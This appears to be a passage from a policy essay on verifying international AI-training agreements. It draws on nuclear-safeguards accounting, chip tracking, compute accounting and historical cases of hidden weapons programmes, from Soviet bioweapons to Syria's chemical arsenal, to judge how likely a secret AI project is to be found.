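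Inspectors at such a plant could miss much more than 80 kg. The 1 per cent is a standard deviation, so if they raised the alarm at 80 kg they would accuse an honest operator about one year in six. They usually compromise by accepting false alarms 5 per cent of the time, which puts the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. To have a 95 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, a real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose 1990 paper Lyman was revisiting, got 246 kg from the same formula, which implies that he assumed a slightly smaller flow. A loss of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6.

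More frequent inventories help, because less plutonium passes through the plant between one and the next.

| Time between inventories | Plutonium handled | 1% error | Loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

The last row is not achievable in practice. Lyman noted that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment. Operators who want frequent figures have to estimate the plutonium inside the equipment while it runs, which adds an error that the table leaves out. A slow theft would also be harder to spot than a sudden one, since 8 kg over a year is only about 150 grams a week.

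Lyman's cases suggest that real plants do worse than the formula. The owner of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, had claimed to track its plutonium in near-real time. In 2005 the plant's staff discovered that a pipe had been leaking for months and that the spilled liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The accounting department was the first to notice the discrepancy, but only eight months after the leak began. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, and Euratom, the European agency responsible for Thorp, had the same goal.

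At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator attributed it to powder stuck in the equipment, but its instruments could measure the powder only to within about 15 per cent. Fifteen per cent of 69 kg is more than 8 kg, enough for a bomb, so the IAEA could not rule out that this much was missing. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and took about two years to bring the MUF below 10 kg.

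Lyman worked for an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and his cases are now more than twenty years old. He took the unchanged 1 per cent standard as a sign that measurement had barely improved. This is weak evidence, because the IAEA set the standard in the 1970s and still published it in 2022, regardless of what the best instruments could do by then. But modest improvements could not close the gap. To detect a loss of 8 kg with an annual inventory at a plant of this size, the operator would have to reduce the error from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

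A ban on reprocessing avoids this problem. The permitted output is zero, so inspectors don't have to subtract one large, uncertain number from another, and any newly separated plutonium they find is a violation. Apart from older stocks, the country's plutonium remains in spent fuel assemblies, which can be counted and are highly radioactive. A thief would need about two assemblies to obtain a significant quantity. The international agency in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have faced the same measurement error, but no national government would have been in charge of the plutonium the agency could not account for.

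### What seals and cameras add

Inspectors use seals and cameras, which the IAEA calls containment and surveillance, to find out whether anyone could have moved material. They can measure the contents of a container once, seal it, and afterwards check only that the seal is unbroken. This saves a lot of work at reactors that run for about 18 months between refuellings. If the reactor core has stayed under seal since the last inventory, inspectors don't check the fuel inside until the operator next opens the core.

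At a reprocessing plant, cameras and radiation detectors at the exits can reveal a removal far too small to show up in the material accounts. The 263 kg in the example is therefore the limit of accounting alone, and the whole system should detect smaller removals. The improvement is hard to state in kilograms because it depends on whether inspectors have covered every way out of the building, and for that they rely on the earlier check of the plant's design.

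The method also requires that inspectors can return. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the American strikes of June 2025, which is more than ten significant quantities (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites*, 2026). In July 2025, the agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025). Iran replied in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). In June 2026, the agency still lacked the access it needed to verify the material.

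### Registering and tracing chips

Chips are easier to monitor than software and have fewer other uses than electricity. They are also separate items that can be counted, like fuel rods, rather than a material that has to be measured, like plutonium solution. An honest count should therefore match the register exactly.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways of keeping such a register. In the simpler one, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. States could start this immediately if they allowed the visits. In the other, each chip reports its location by answering signals from servers around the world. The time each answer takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, so the method fails if the owner can extract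 the key and use it to answer from somewhere else.

Either way, verifiers need an unbroken record of each chip's custody from the factory to the data centre. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to register at the factory. Owners would have to declare the chips already in use, and verifiers would check those declarations by inspection. Scher and Thiergart thought tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for undeclared data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites.

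A register of chips alone is weaker evidence of compliance than an account of plutonium. Plutonium can be used in a bomb wherever it is held, but the same chip can help train a forbidden system or answer customers' questions. An enrichment plant is dual-use too, but its operator would have to reconfigure the machines to make bomb material. A data centre's operator would only have to change the software, and the building could look the same.

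### Checking what declared chips compute

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapted a framework used by the IAEA so that it applies to computing. They say the verifier must establish four things: that the owners of large clusters did the work they declared, that this work complied with the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters went undeclared. A sensible violator would exploit the weakest of these checks, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance that this check catches the violation.

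Baker and colleagues then proposed six layers of verification. Each layer alone would cover all four parts if it worked fully, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved system software and logs its activity | States may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
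| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record signs such as power use, and verifiers re-run samples of the declared work | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
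| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies, hacking and interception | Third parties have trouble checking the findings |

Verifiers use the sensors for a method called compute accounting, which resembles the plutonium balance. The owner logs every job, and verifiers rerun a random sample of the jobs on a secure cluster to check whether the results match. They use the sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did in total. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of it, too little remains for a hidden training run.

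The remainder can still be large. A declared data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a month. With the chips working at half their top speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would need about 280,000 chip-hours, or less than 4 per cent of that total. If the accounts left 1 per cent of the computing unexplained, as in the plutonium example, a forbidden run could fit into the gap in just under four months. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, two such runs would fit every month. As with plutonium, the error grows with the size of the facility while the dangerous amount stays the same.

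Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, not for a limit as low as the draft treaty's. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times that limit. Baker and colleagues thought the chip features and network taps might be precise enough for cases where a powerful model runs on only a few chips, but that the sensors and personnel-based layers probably would not be.

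Scher and Thiergart favoured limiting the data exchanged between groups of chips, which inspectors could do without seeing any code. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while a model that is only answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, and restrict the data flowing in and out of each group so tightly that the groups could not train a model together. But 128 H100s at half speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about three months. The method would suit a treaty with a higher ceiling, but a treaty as strict as the draft would need smaller groups or a further check on what each group was doing.

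Inspectors need much closer access to verify the content of the work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how they might get it without seeing the secrets. During a run, the chips or the network equipment produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the data without revealing them. The owner later sends the real data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the data match the string, so the owner cannot substitute a harmless program. They then run the verifier's tests, and only the results leave the data centre.

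This scheme still requires states to trust the hardware that makes the commitments. Harack and colleagues thought it infeasible to verify the whole structure of an advanced chip after manufacture without destroying it, so one state could not easily confirm that another's chip works as claimed. Devices outside the chip can be simpler and use older manufacturing methods, which lets both sides examine them or make them together. The report estimated that engineers might build and install such devices after several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread.

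### What engineers have built and tested

Confidential computing, the most advanced of the technical methods, is a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. By 2025, Nvidia, Huawei, Google and others had built it into their chips or announced plans to. Britain's AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests on AI models in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues mention the pilot but give no results, and they expect that attackers could break current versions of confidential computing. The pilot's partners were also willing, so it could not show how well the technology would hold up against a state trying to deceive the tester.

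The other technical layers were further behind. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that suitable network taps and sensors still had to be found or designed and manufactured. Nobody could yet prove from the intercepted traffic that a cluster did only the declared work. Baker and colleagues thought whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner because these need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

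Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They assumed that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that algorithms will improve quickly. The forecast concerns equipment that mostly did not exist at the time. They said states could immediately verify agreements to pool AI resources in a common project, but only in the sense that the partners can tell whether anybody misuses the pooled resources.

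### Enough access to reassure, but not to endanger

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have tried to explain why arms control is so rare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on the website War on the Rocks, summarises their argument and applies it to AI. Each state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if the least access that would reassure one side is no more than the other can safely give. In the dead zone that Vaynman and Volpe described, no level of access is both enough to reassure one side and safe for the other to give.

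To check the size of a training run in a large data centre, a monitor might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily they have been used. From the same information, the monitor could also learn how quickly the country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve the armed forces.

How much access is enough is also a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

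Daley argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. He imagines a treaty between the United States and China that allows large training runs as long as the parties declare them in advance and accept monitoring. Better analysis that makes undeclared runs easier to detect also lets the monitor infer more from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments. The monitored state then restricts the data it provides. This creates more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to insist on a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

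Daley does not show how strong any of these effects would be, and one historical example suggests the opposite. Harack and colleagues note that new methods for verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War widened the range of possible agreements and eventually helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Daley's cycle would also weaken if technology could reveal only whether a state was complying, which is the purpose of the neutral data centre. He calls this property filterability and wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but regards it as conjecture whether the same could work for a whole treaty against a determined state. Even a series of pass-or-fail results would show when a laboratory was busy.

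Inspectors would also have to detect a forbidden run quickly because, as Daley points out, a warning comes too late once someone has trained and copied the model. Ten thousand H100s at half speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, so monthly inspections like the IAEA's would be too infrequent. Monitoring would have to be almost continuous, which would reveal more about the laboratory.

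### Which strategy needs closer access

A complete shutdown would require the least access at declared sites. If states switched off all their large clusters, inspectors could count the chips, seal the racks and read the electricity meters without seeing any code. They would still learn how much hardware a state owned, but not what its engineers knew how to do with it. A closed reprocessing plant is similarly easy to check, while a working one needs constant measurement and close cooperation. Lyman quotes the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards as saying that full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator was the most important factor in their success. He reasonably concludes that the same system would probably fail in a hostile country.

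Managed continuation usually requires more, because if a licence depends on what a model can do or what data went into it, somebody has to test the model and examine the data. Scher and Thiergart warned that even perfect security would not make such checks reliable, because the science of testing AI models is still young. Inspectors could confirm that they had the right model and still miss a dangerous ability.

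But what inspectors must check depends more on the details of the rule than on whether it is part of a ban or a licence. Daley's treaty is a form of managed continuation, and its inspectors would need to know only how large each training run was. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans large runs, yet its inspectors have to read the code of smaller ones. A halt on models above a certain level of ability, whatever compute they used, would need the same tests as a licence.

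States may also demand more certainty under a ban, because those that complied would have nothing to match a successful violator. Closely inspecting registered data centres would add little certainty, since a state that broke the ban would be unlikely to do so at a monitored site. Other states would want access to undeclared sites, such as military bases and private factories, and many governments would find that harder to grant than a visit to a closed data centre.

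## How past secret programmes were hidden and found

The table lists seven cases in which a state or a group of firms hid forbidden or undeclared work and outsiders later found out what it was. Six concern weapons or technology that could produce them. The seventh is the illegal production of CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas once common in insulating foam. Each period begins when the hidden work started, or when the rule took effect if that was later. It ends when outsiders had evidence, rather than just a suspicion, of what the work was. North Korea has two rows because it hid two separate routes to a bomb.

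| Programme | Rule in force | Time until outsiders established it | What exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975, no inspection | About 14 years (1975–1989) | A defector | Denials, an admission in 1992 and limited visits; military laboratories stayed closed |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspection of declared material | About 10 years (1981–1991) | Inspectors with special powers after a lost war, guided by intelligence | Inspectors destroyed the equipment |
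| North Korea's plutonium | Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1985, inspections only from 1992 | About 3 years (1989–1992) | Inspectors' samples, then satellite images | Refusal of further access, a freeze in 1994, a nuclear test in 2006 |
| North Korea's enrichment | The same treaty and the 1994 freeze | About 5 years (late 1990s–2002), but no outsider saw a plant until 2010 | Intelligence on purchases, later North Korea's own invitation | Collapse of the freeze; enrichment continued |
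| Syria's reactor | Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspection of declared material | About 6 years (2001–2007) | Photographs from inside the building | Israel bombed it |
| Iran's plant at Natanz | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with late notice of new plants allowed | About 17 years for the enrichment work (1985–2002), about 2 for the plant | An exile group, then satellite images and inspectors' samples | Iran declared the plant and later enriched there; sanctions and negotiations |
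| Syria's undeclared chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention, with inspection | More than 12 years (2013–2026) | A new government opened sites and files | Destruction began in August 2026 |
| CFC-11 from eastern China | Montreal Protocol, production phased out by 2010 | 5 to 6 years (about 2012–2018) | Air sampling | A Chinese crackdown; emissions fell back by 2019 |

Several of the start dates are estimates, and the end dates depend on how much proof is required. Western governments had good reason to suspect the Soviet programme after an accident in 1979, but they needed another ten years to learn what was there. Inspectors doubted Syria's chemical declaration within a year of receiving it and needed another twelve years to learn what Syria had.

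### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet case matters most for the argument about relinquishment, because Joy used the Biological Weapons Convention as his model in 2000. President Boris Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive programme in breach of the convention.

Britain proposed a draft treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, and the United States announced the end of its programme that November. In his testimony to the American Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) recounted that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. The verification provision was never restored, and *Compliance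 & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), a report by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), still called verification "elusive".

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributed the programme's expansion partly to scientific lobbying. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov saw military money as the way to catch up in genetic engineering. According to former weapons scientists, he said the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though the remark may be apocryphal. Zilinskas reconstructed the decision to expand largely from interviews because the documents on it remain classified.

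Distrust of the Americans helped the lobbyists. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told the scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The Americans had encouraged this belief. Leitenberg described an FBI and US Army deception operation in which a double agent told Soviet intelligence, after the 1969 announcement, that a secret American programme continued. The White House learned of the operation in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with Soviet officials that the operation had not affected their decision. But with no inspectors, the United States had no accepted way to prove that it had ended its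 programme, so Soviet officials who wanted one of their own could go on claiming that the American programme continued.

The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some facilities belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1973. The programme kept at least seven or eight plants in reserve, which could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. A peacetime visitor to a reserve plant might therefore have seen no forbidden production. Zilinskas wrote that the programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was illegal. Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn what the top leadership had decided or how the armed forces meant to use the weapons.

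The first strong public clue came in 1979, when an accident at a weapons factory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence had collected a good deal of evidence of an offensive programme, though not enough to persuade their leaders to confront Moscow. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain (in late October according to Leitenberg, in March according to Zilinskas). According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat now known as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. His book *Biohazard* describes a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Chas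 (2022) credits the two men with revealing the full extent of the programme.

In March 1990 the American and British governments asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. By Leitenberg's count, their leaders and officials raised the issue as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that President Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he denied it each time. But he agreed to let the two governments visit Biopreparat, and in January 1991 a joint team went to four institutes that Pasechnik had described. Months of negotiation over the terms had given the hosts time to prepare. They closed some rooms, citing quarantine, and gave unconvincing civilian explanations for the equipment in others. The visitors left with their suspicions confirmed but without conclusive evidence.

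After Yeltsin's admission, Russia agreed in September 1992 to let American and British teams visit any non-military biological site at any time. In 1993 and 1994 the teams saw hardened production buildings, rooms for filling weapons and much stronger containment than the current work required. Russia never let them into its military laboratories, and the talks ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to visitors in 2014, when Leitenberg testified that nobody outside knew whether or when the programme had ended. Foreigners had better access to the civilian institutes that American and European programmes paid to convert, where they could keep observing the work.

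After the discovery of the largest known breach of the convention, Russia had also insisted on return visits. In February 1994 its inspectors toured two plants of the American drug company Pfizer, which let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The visit alarmed the American pharmaceutical industry, whose hostility contributed to America's decision in 2001 to reject the draft inspection protocol, leaving the convention without inspectors.

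It is hard to say how well an inspectorate would have done. Even prepared hosts could not make a weapons institute look entirely innocent, which suggests that inspectors making regular visits would have raised the alarm sooner. But the 1991 teams went to the right buildings and asked the right questions because a former director had briefed them.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check declared reactor fuel. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* notes that Iraq also developed its secret enrichment methods at Tuwaitha. Safeguards then applied to declared material, so inspectors visited the buildings that held it and had no routine right to inspect the site's other buildings.

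The whole programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991 and had to accept inspectors who could go anywhere. Before that, according to the IAEA, the press had speculated for years but nobody had given the agency hard information. The inspectors first searched for centrifuges, the efficient modern way to enrich uranium. They soon found that Iraq had put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped because it used so much electricity. Intelligence reports and a defector pointed the inspectors to the equipment. According to exportcontrols.info, Iraq had taken the separators apart and hidden them, and after being caught it laid the parts out in a field for inspection.

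Iraq's nuclear weapons programme escaped both the inspectors and the intelligence services of countries that were worried about Iraq, despite its size. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, value the effort between 1981 and 1991 at $5–10 billion and put its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* reports that Iraq could have produced large amounts of weapons material by the mid-1990s.

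Even unlimited access in Iraq did not reveal everything quickly. In late 1991, the team on the IAEA's eighth inspection thought the effort should gradually shift from searching to monitoring. In August 1995, General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials then told the IAEA about a crash programme they had begun soon after invading Kuwait in 1990. The programme was meant to produce a bomb sooner by using reactor fuel that the inspectors had been checking.

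The failure in Iraq led the IAEA to seek access to more places and to take dust samples from buildings and equipment. These samples first proved useful in North Korea, which had joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. That year it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion in 1990. The inspectors could check this because one isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several separations between 1989 and 1991.

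The inspectors showed within months that the declaration was false, but they could not tell how much plutonium it left out. American satellite images showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. Inspecting them might have settled the question, but North Korea refused to open them and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production but left the discrepancy unresolved.

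North Korea then bought enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American intelligence traced some of the purchases, and the United States confronted North Korea in October 2002 without knowing where the centrifuges were. In November 2010 the North Koreans showed visiting American scientists, including the former weapons-laboratory director Siegfried Hecker, a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. Satellites can detect a working reactor's cooling system, but an enrichment hall gives off little heat and can look like any other industrial building.

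### Syria's reactor and Iran's enrichment plant

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help, according to American officials. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for, because its outer walls disguised the reactor's shape. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, which showed that it was a reactor, and bombed it that September. Syria then cleared the site. The IAEA heard about the reactor from the United States only in April 2008. Inspectors who visited in June found particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

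In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an Iranian exile group, announced that a secret nuclear plant was under construction at Natanz. Many observers suspect that an intelligence service gave the group the information. Analysts in Washington then found the site in commercial satellite images and identified it as a probable enrichment plant, and IAEA officials visited in February 2003.

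Iran did not violate its agreement with the IAEA merely by building the plant in secret. The agreement then required Iran to describe a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and none had arrived. Iran did breach the agreement by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran. Inspectors' samples revealed traces of the uranium in 2003, although Iran had renovated the building. The IAEA traced the enrichment work back to 1985.

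Once the world knew about Natanz, Iran declared the plant, admitted inspectors and maintained that it was for civilian fuel, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. Syria could not do the same with its reactor, which it had never declared and which served no power station, so it denied that the building was a reactor.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American attack. It declared 26 sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and other countries helped to remove and destroy the chemicals it had listed. Unlike the biological convention, the chemical convention had professional inspectors and allowed members to request a challenge inspection.

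The inspectors soon found that documents, samples and interviews did not match Syria's declaration. The OPCW (2026) reported in January that it had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might have withheld or that nobody had verified. Syria used sarin again in 2017, which left little doubt that it had kept some. For more than a decade, outsiders knew that the declaration was incomplete but could not say what was missing or where it was.

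More about Syria's chemical weapons programme began to emerge after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, information given to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 other sites might have been involved. The new government let inspectors visit whatever they asked to see. In May 2026 they found dozens of bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites, Newsday reported. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, and that Syria had by then arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Syria had also detained 18 suspects, including senior military and technical officials, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*.

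Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. The newspaper's Arabic edition added that this was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, and that in early November a team identified more equipment that had probably served the programme. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubted that his country could ever submit a fully accurate declaration, citing Israeli air strikes as one reason (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

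Syria's partial honesty made the inspectors' work harder to finish. Because it had surrendered a large stockpile, every remaining discrepancy had a possible innocent explanation, such as poor records or the civil war. The inspectors did well to keep the case open for more than ten years while the government obstructed them. But they made the find because of a revolution, which a treaty cannot provide for.

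### A ban checked from the air

The CFC-11 case went differently because the evidence crossed borders by itself. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, all member states agreed to phase out the gas, developing countries by 2010. Stations around the world sample the air, and scientists estimate global emissions from a simple balance:

annual emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed that year

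Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys roughly 2 per cent of atmospheric CFC-11 each year. Once production ended, emissions from old foam and refrigerators should have dwindled and the concentration should have fallen steadily. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

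Measurements taken downwind of a source can help locate it, which a global average cannot do. Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with wind models to trace where polluted air had come from. In 2019 they attributed an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies told its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions were back near their level before the rise.

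Researchers did not need China's permission to discover the violation, and they later used the same instruments to confirm that it had largely stopped. No other case in the table offers such a check on whether the remedy worked. But data from the Asian stations accounted for only about half of the global increase in emissions, and other regions had too few stations to locate the rest. Much of the illegal gas was also still sealed inside new foam, so the emissions understated how much the factories had produced.

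The method works because CFC-11 has no significant natural source, survives in the air for about fifty years and inevitably leaks from the products that contain it. A biological laboratory releases nothing comparable unless it has an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. Data centres give off a great deal of heat whether the AI models they train are legal or forbidden. The CFC-11 offenders were private firms, and once the evidence was public the Chinese government had more to gain from closing them than from protecting them. In the weapons cases, the government that would have had to act on the evidence was itself the violator.

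### Cover inside and outside permitted industry

The Soviet programme and the CFC-11 trade were both hidden inside permitted industry. Biopreparat did some genuine civilian work, and the Chinese firms made a legal product with an illegal ingredient. North Korea separated its undeclared plutonium in a plant it described to inspectors as a radiochemical laboratory. Syria, which had almost no nuclear industry, instead built its reactor at an isolated desert site. Iraq used both kinds of cover, developing its methods at an inspected research centre and building its production plants elsewhere. Iran built Natanz outside the inspected part of its nuclear programme, then claimed it as part of that programme.

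Judging by the periods in the table, programmes inside permitted industry did not stay hidden longer than the others. The clearer difference is that their purpose was harder to prove once outsiders had found the site. Photographs were nearly enough to establish what Syria was building, because the building had no other plausible purpose. The locations of the Soviet institutes were known for years, but even visitors who walked through them could not prove what the institutes were for. Drexler separates finding an activity from classifying it, and permitted industry mainly makes the classifying harder.

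Managed continuation gives a secret programme more cover than a ban does, because the state can still say its work is legitimate. But a narrow relinquishment of the kind Kurzweil wanted also leaves that explanation available. The Soviet Union had formally given up all biological weapons, yet Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind vaccines and other peaceful work that the convention rightly allowed. Only a ban on the whole field would have removed that cover, and it would have meant closing the vaccine plants too.

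Permitted industry also creates witnesses, which weakens the case for a broad ban. Pasechnik defected on a business trip to Paris that his nominally civilian post allowed him to make. Zilinskas notes that everything known about the programme came from people in its civilian component, while none of the officers and officials who ran it has spoken except to deny it. The military facilities are still closed to outsiders. North Korea's false declaration came to light because inspectors had a right to take samples at a declared plant. A total ban would make any discovery more conclusive, but it would also end much of the travel, trade and routine inspection that have helped outsiders discover violations.

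### The programmes nobody found

The table includes only programmes that were found, so it cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. Outsiders eventually found every programme if no others existed, but only half if seven more remain hidden, and the table would look the same in either case. A longer list of discovered programmes would have the same problem.

The periods before discovery are misleading for a related reason. Their median is about eight years, but a programme that began in 2000 and takes forty years to find cannot be on the list yet. Some programmes also end before anyone notices them. South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in secret experiments in 2000. Without that disclosure, the experiments might never have become known. Parts of a known programme can also remain undiscovered, as the closed Russian laboratories show.

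The cases also over-represent opponents of the United States, Britain and Israel. Those countries' intelligence services supplied much of the evidence, and they watch their opponents more closely than their friends.

The table also omits false alarms, so it cannot show how often warnings of a secret programme are correct. In 1998 American intelligence concluded that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ni. North Korea let American inspectors visit twice, and they found no such facility. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it believed that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. Inspectors who searched afterwards found that it had not.

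According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never found an American biological weapons programme between 1971 and 1992, because there was none to find. To Soviet officials, this failure would have looked the same if the Americans had hidden a programme well.

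## Estimating the chance of finding a secret AI project

No treaty limits AI training yet, so there are no violations to count, and the weapons programmes that outsiders discovered do not give a detection rate either. An estimate for AI has to start with the signs an undeclared data centre would produce. A large one uses a great deal of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat. It also needs builders, staff and chips that few companies can make. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats this physical bulk as a main reason to control computing hardware.

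*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting violations by the access each one needs. Some are national technical means, the satellites, sensors and interception that a state can use without anyone's permission. Others work only if the suspected state consents.

| What a site gives away | Where to look for it | Cooperation needed | Main weakness |
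|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | Electricity records | The utility company's | Other industries also draw steady power |
| Heat and cooling equipment | Satellite and aerial images | None for satellites, airspace for aircraft | Small sites use ordinary air conditioning |
| Construction | Repeated satellite images, permits, company documents | Little or none | Images seldom show what a building is for |
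| Chip purchases | Sales, customs and shipping records | That of chip makers and trading states | Smugglers leave false or incomplete records |
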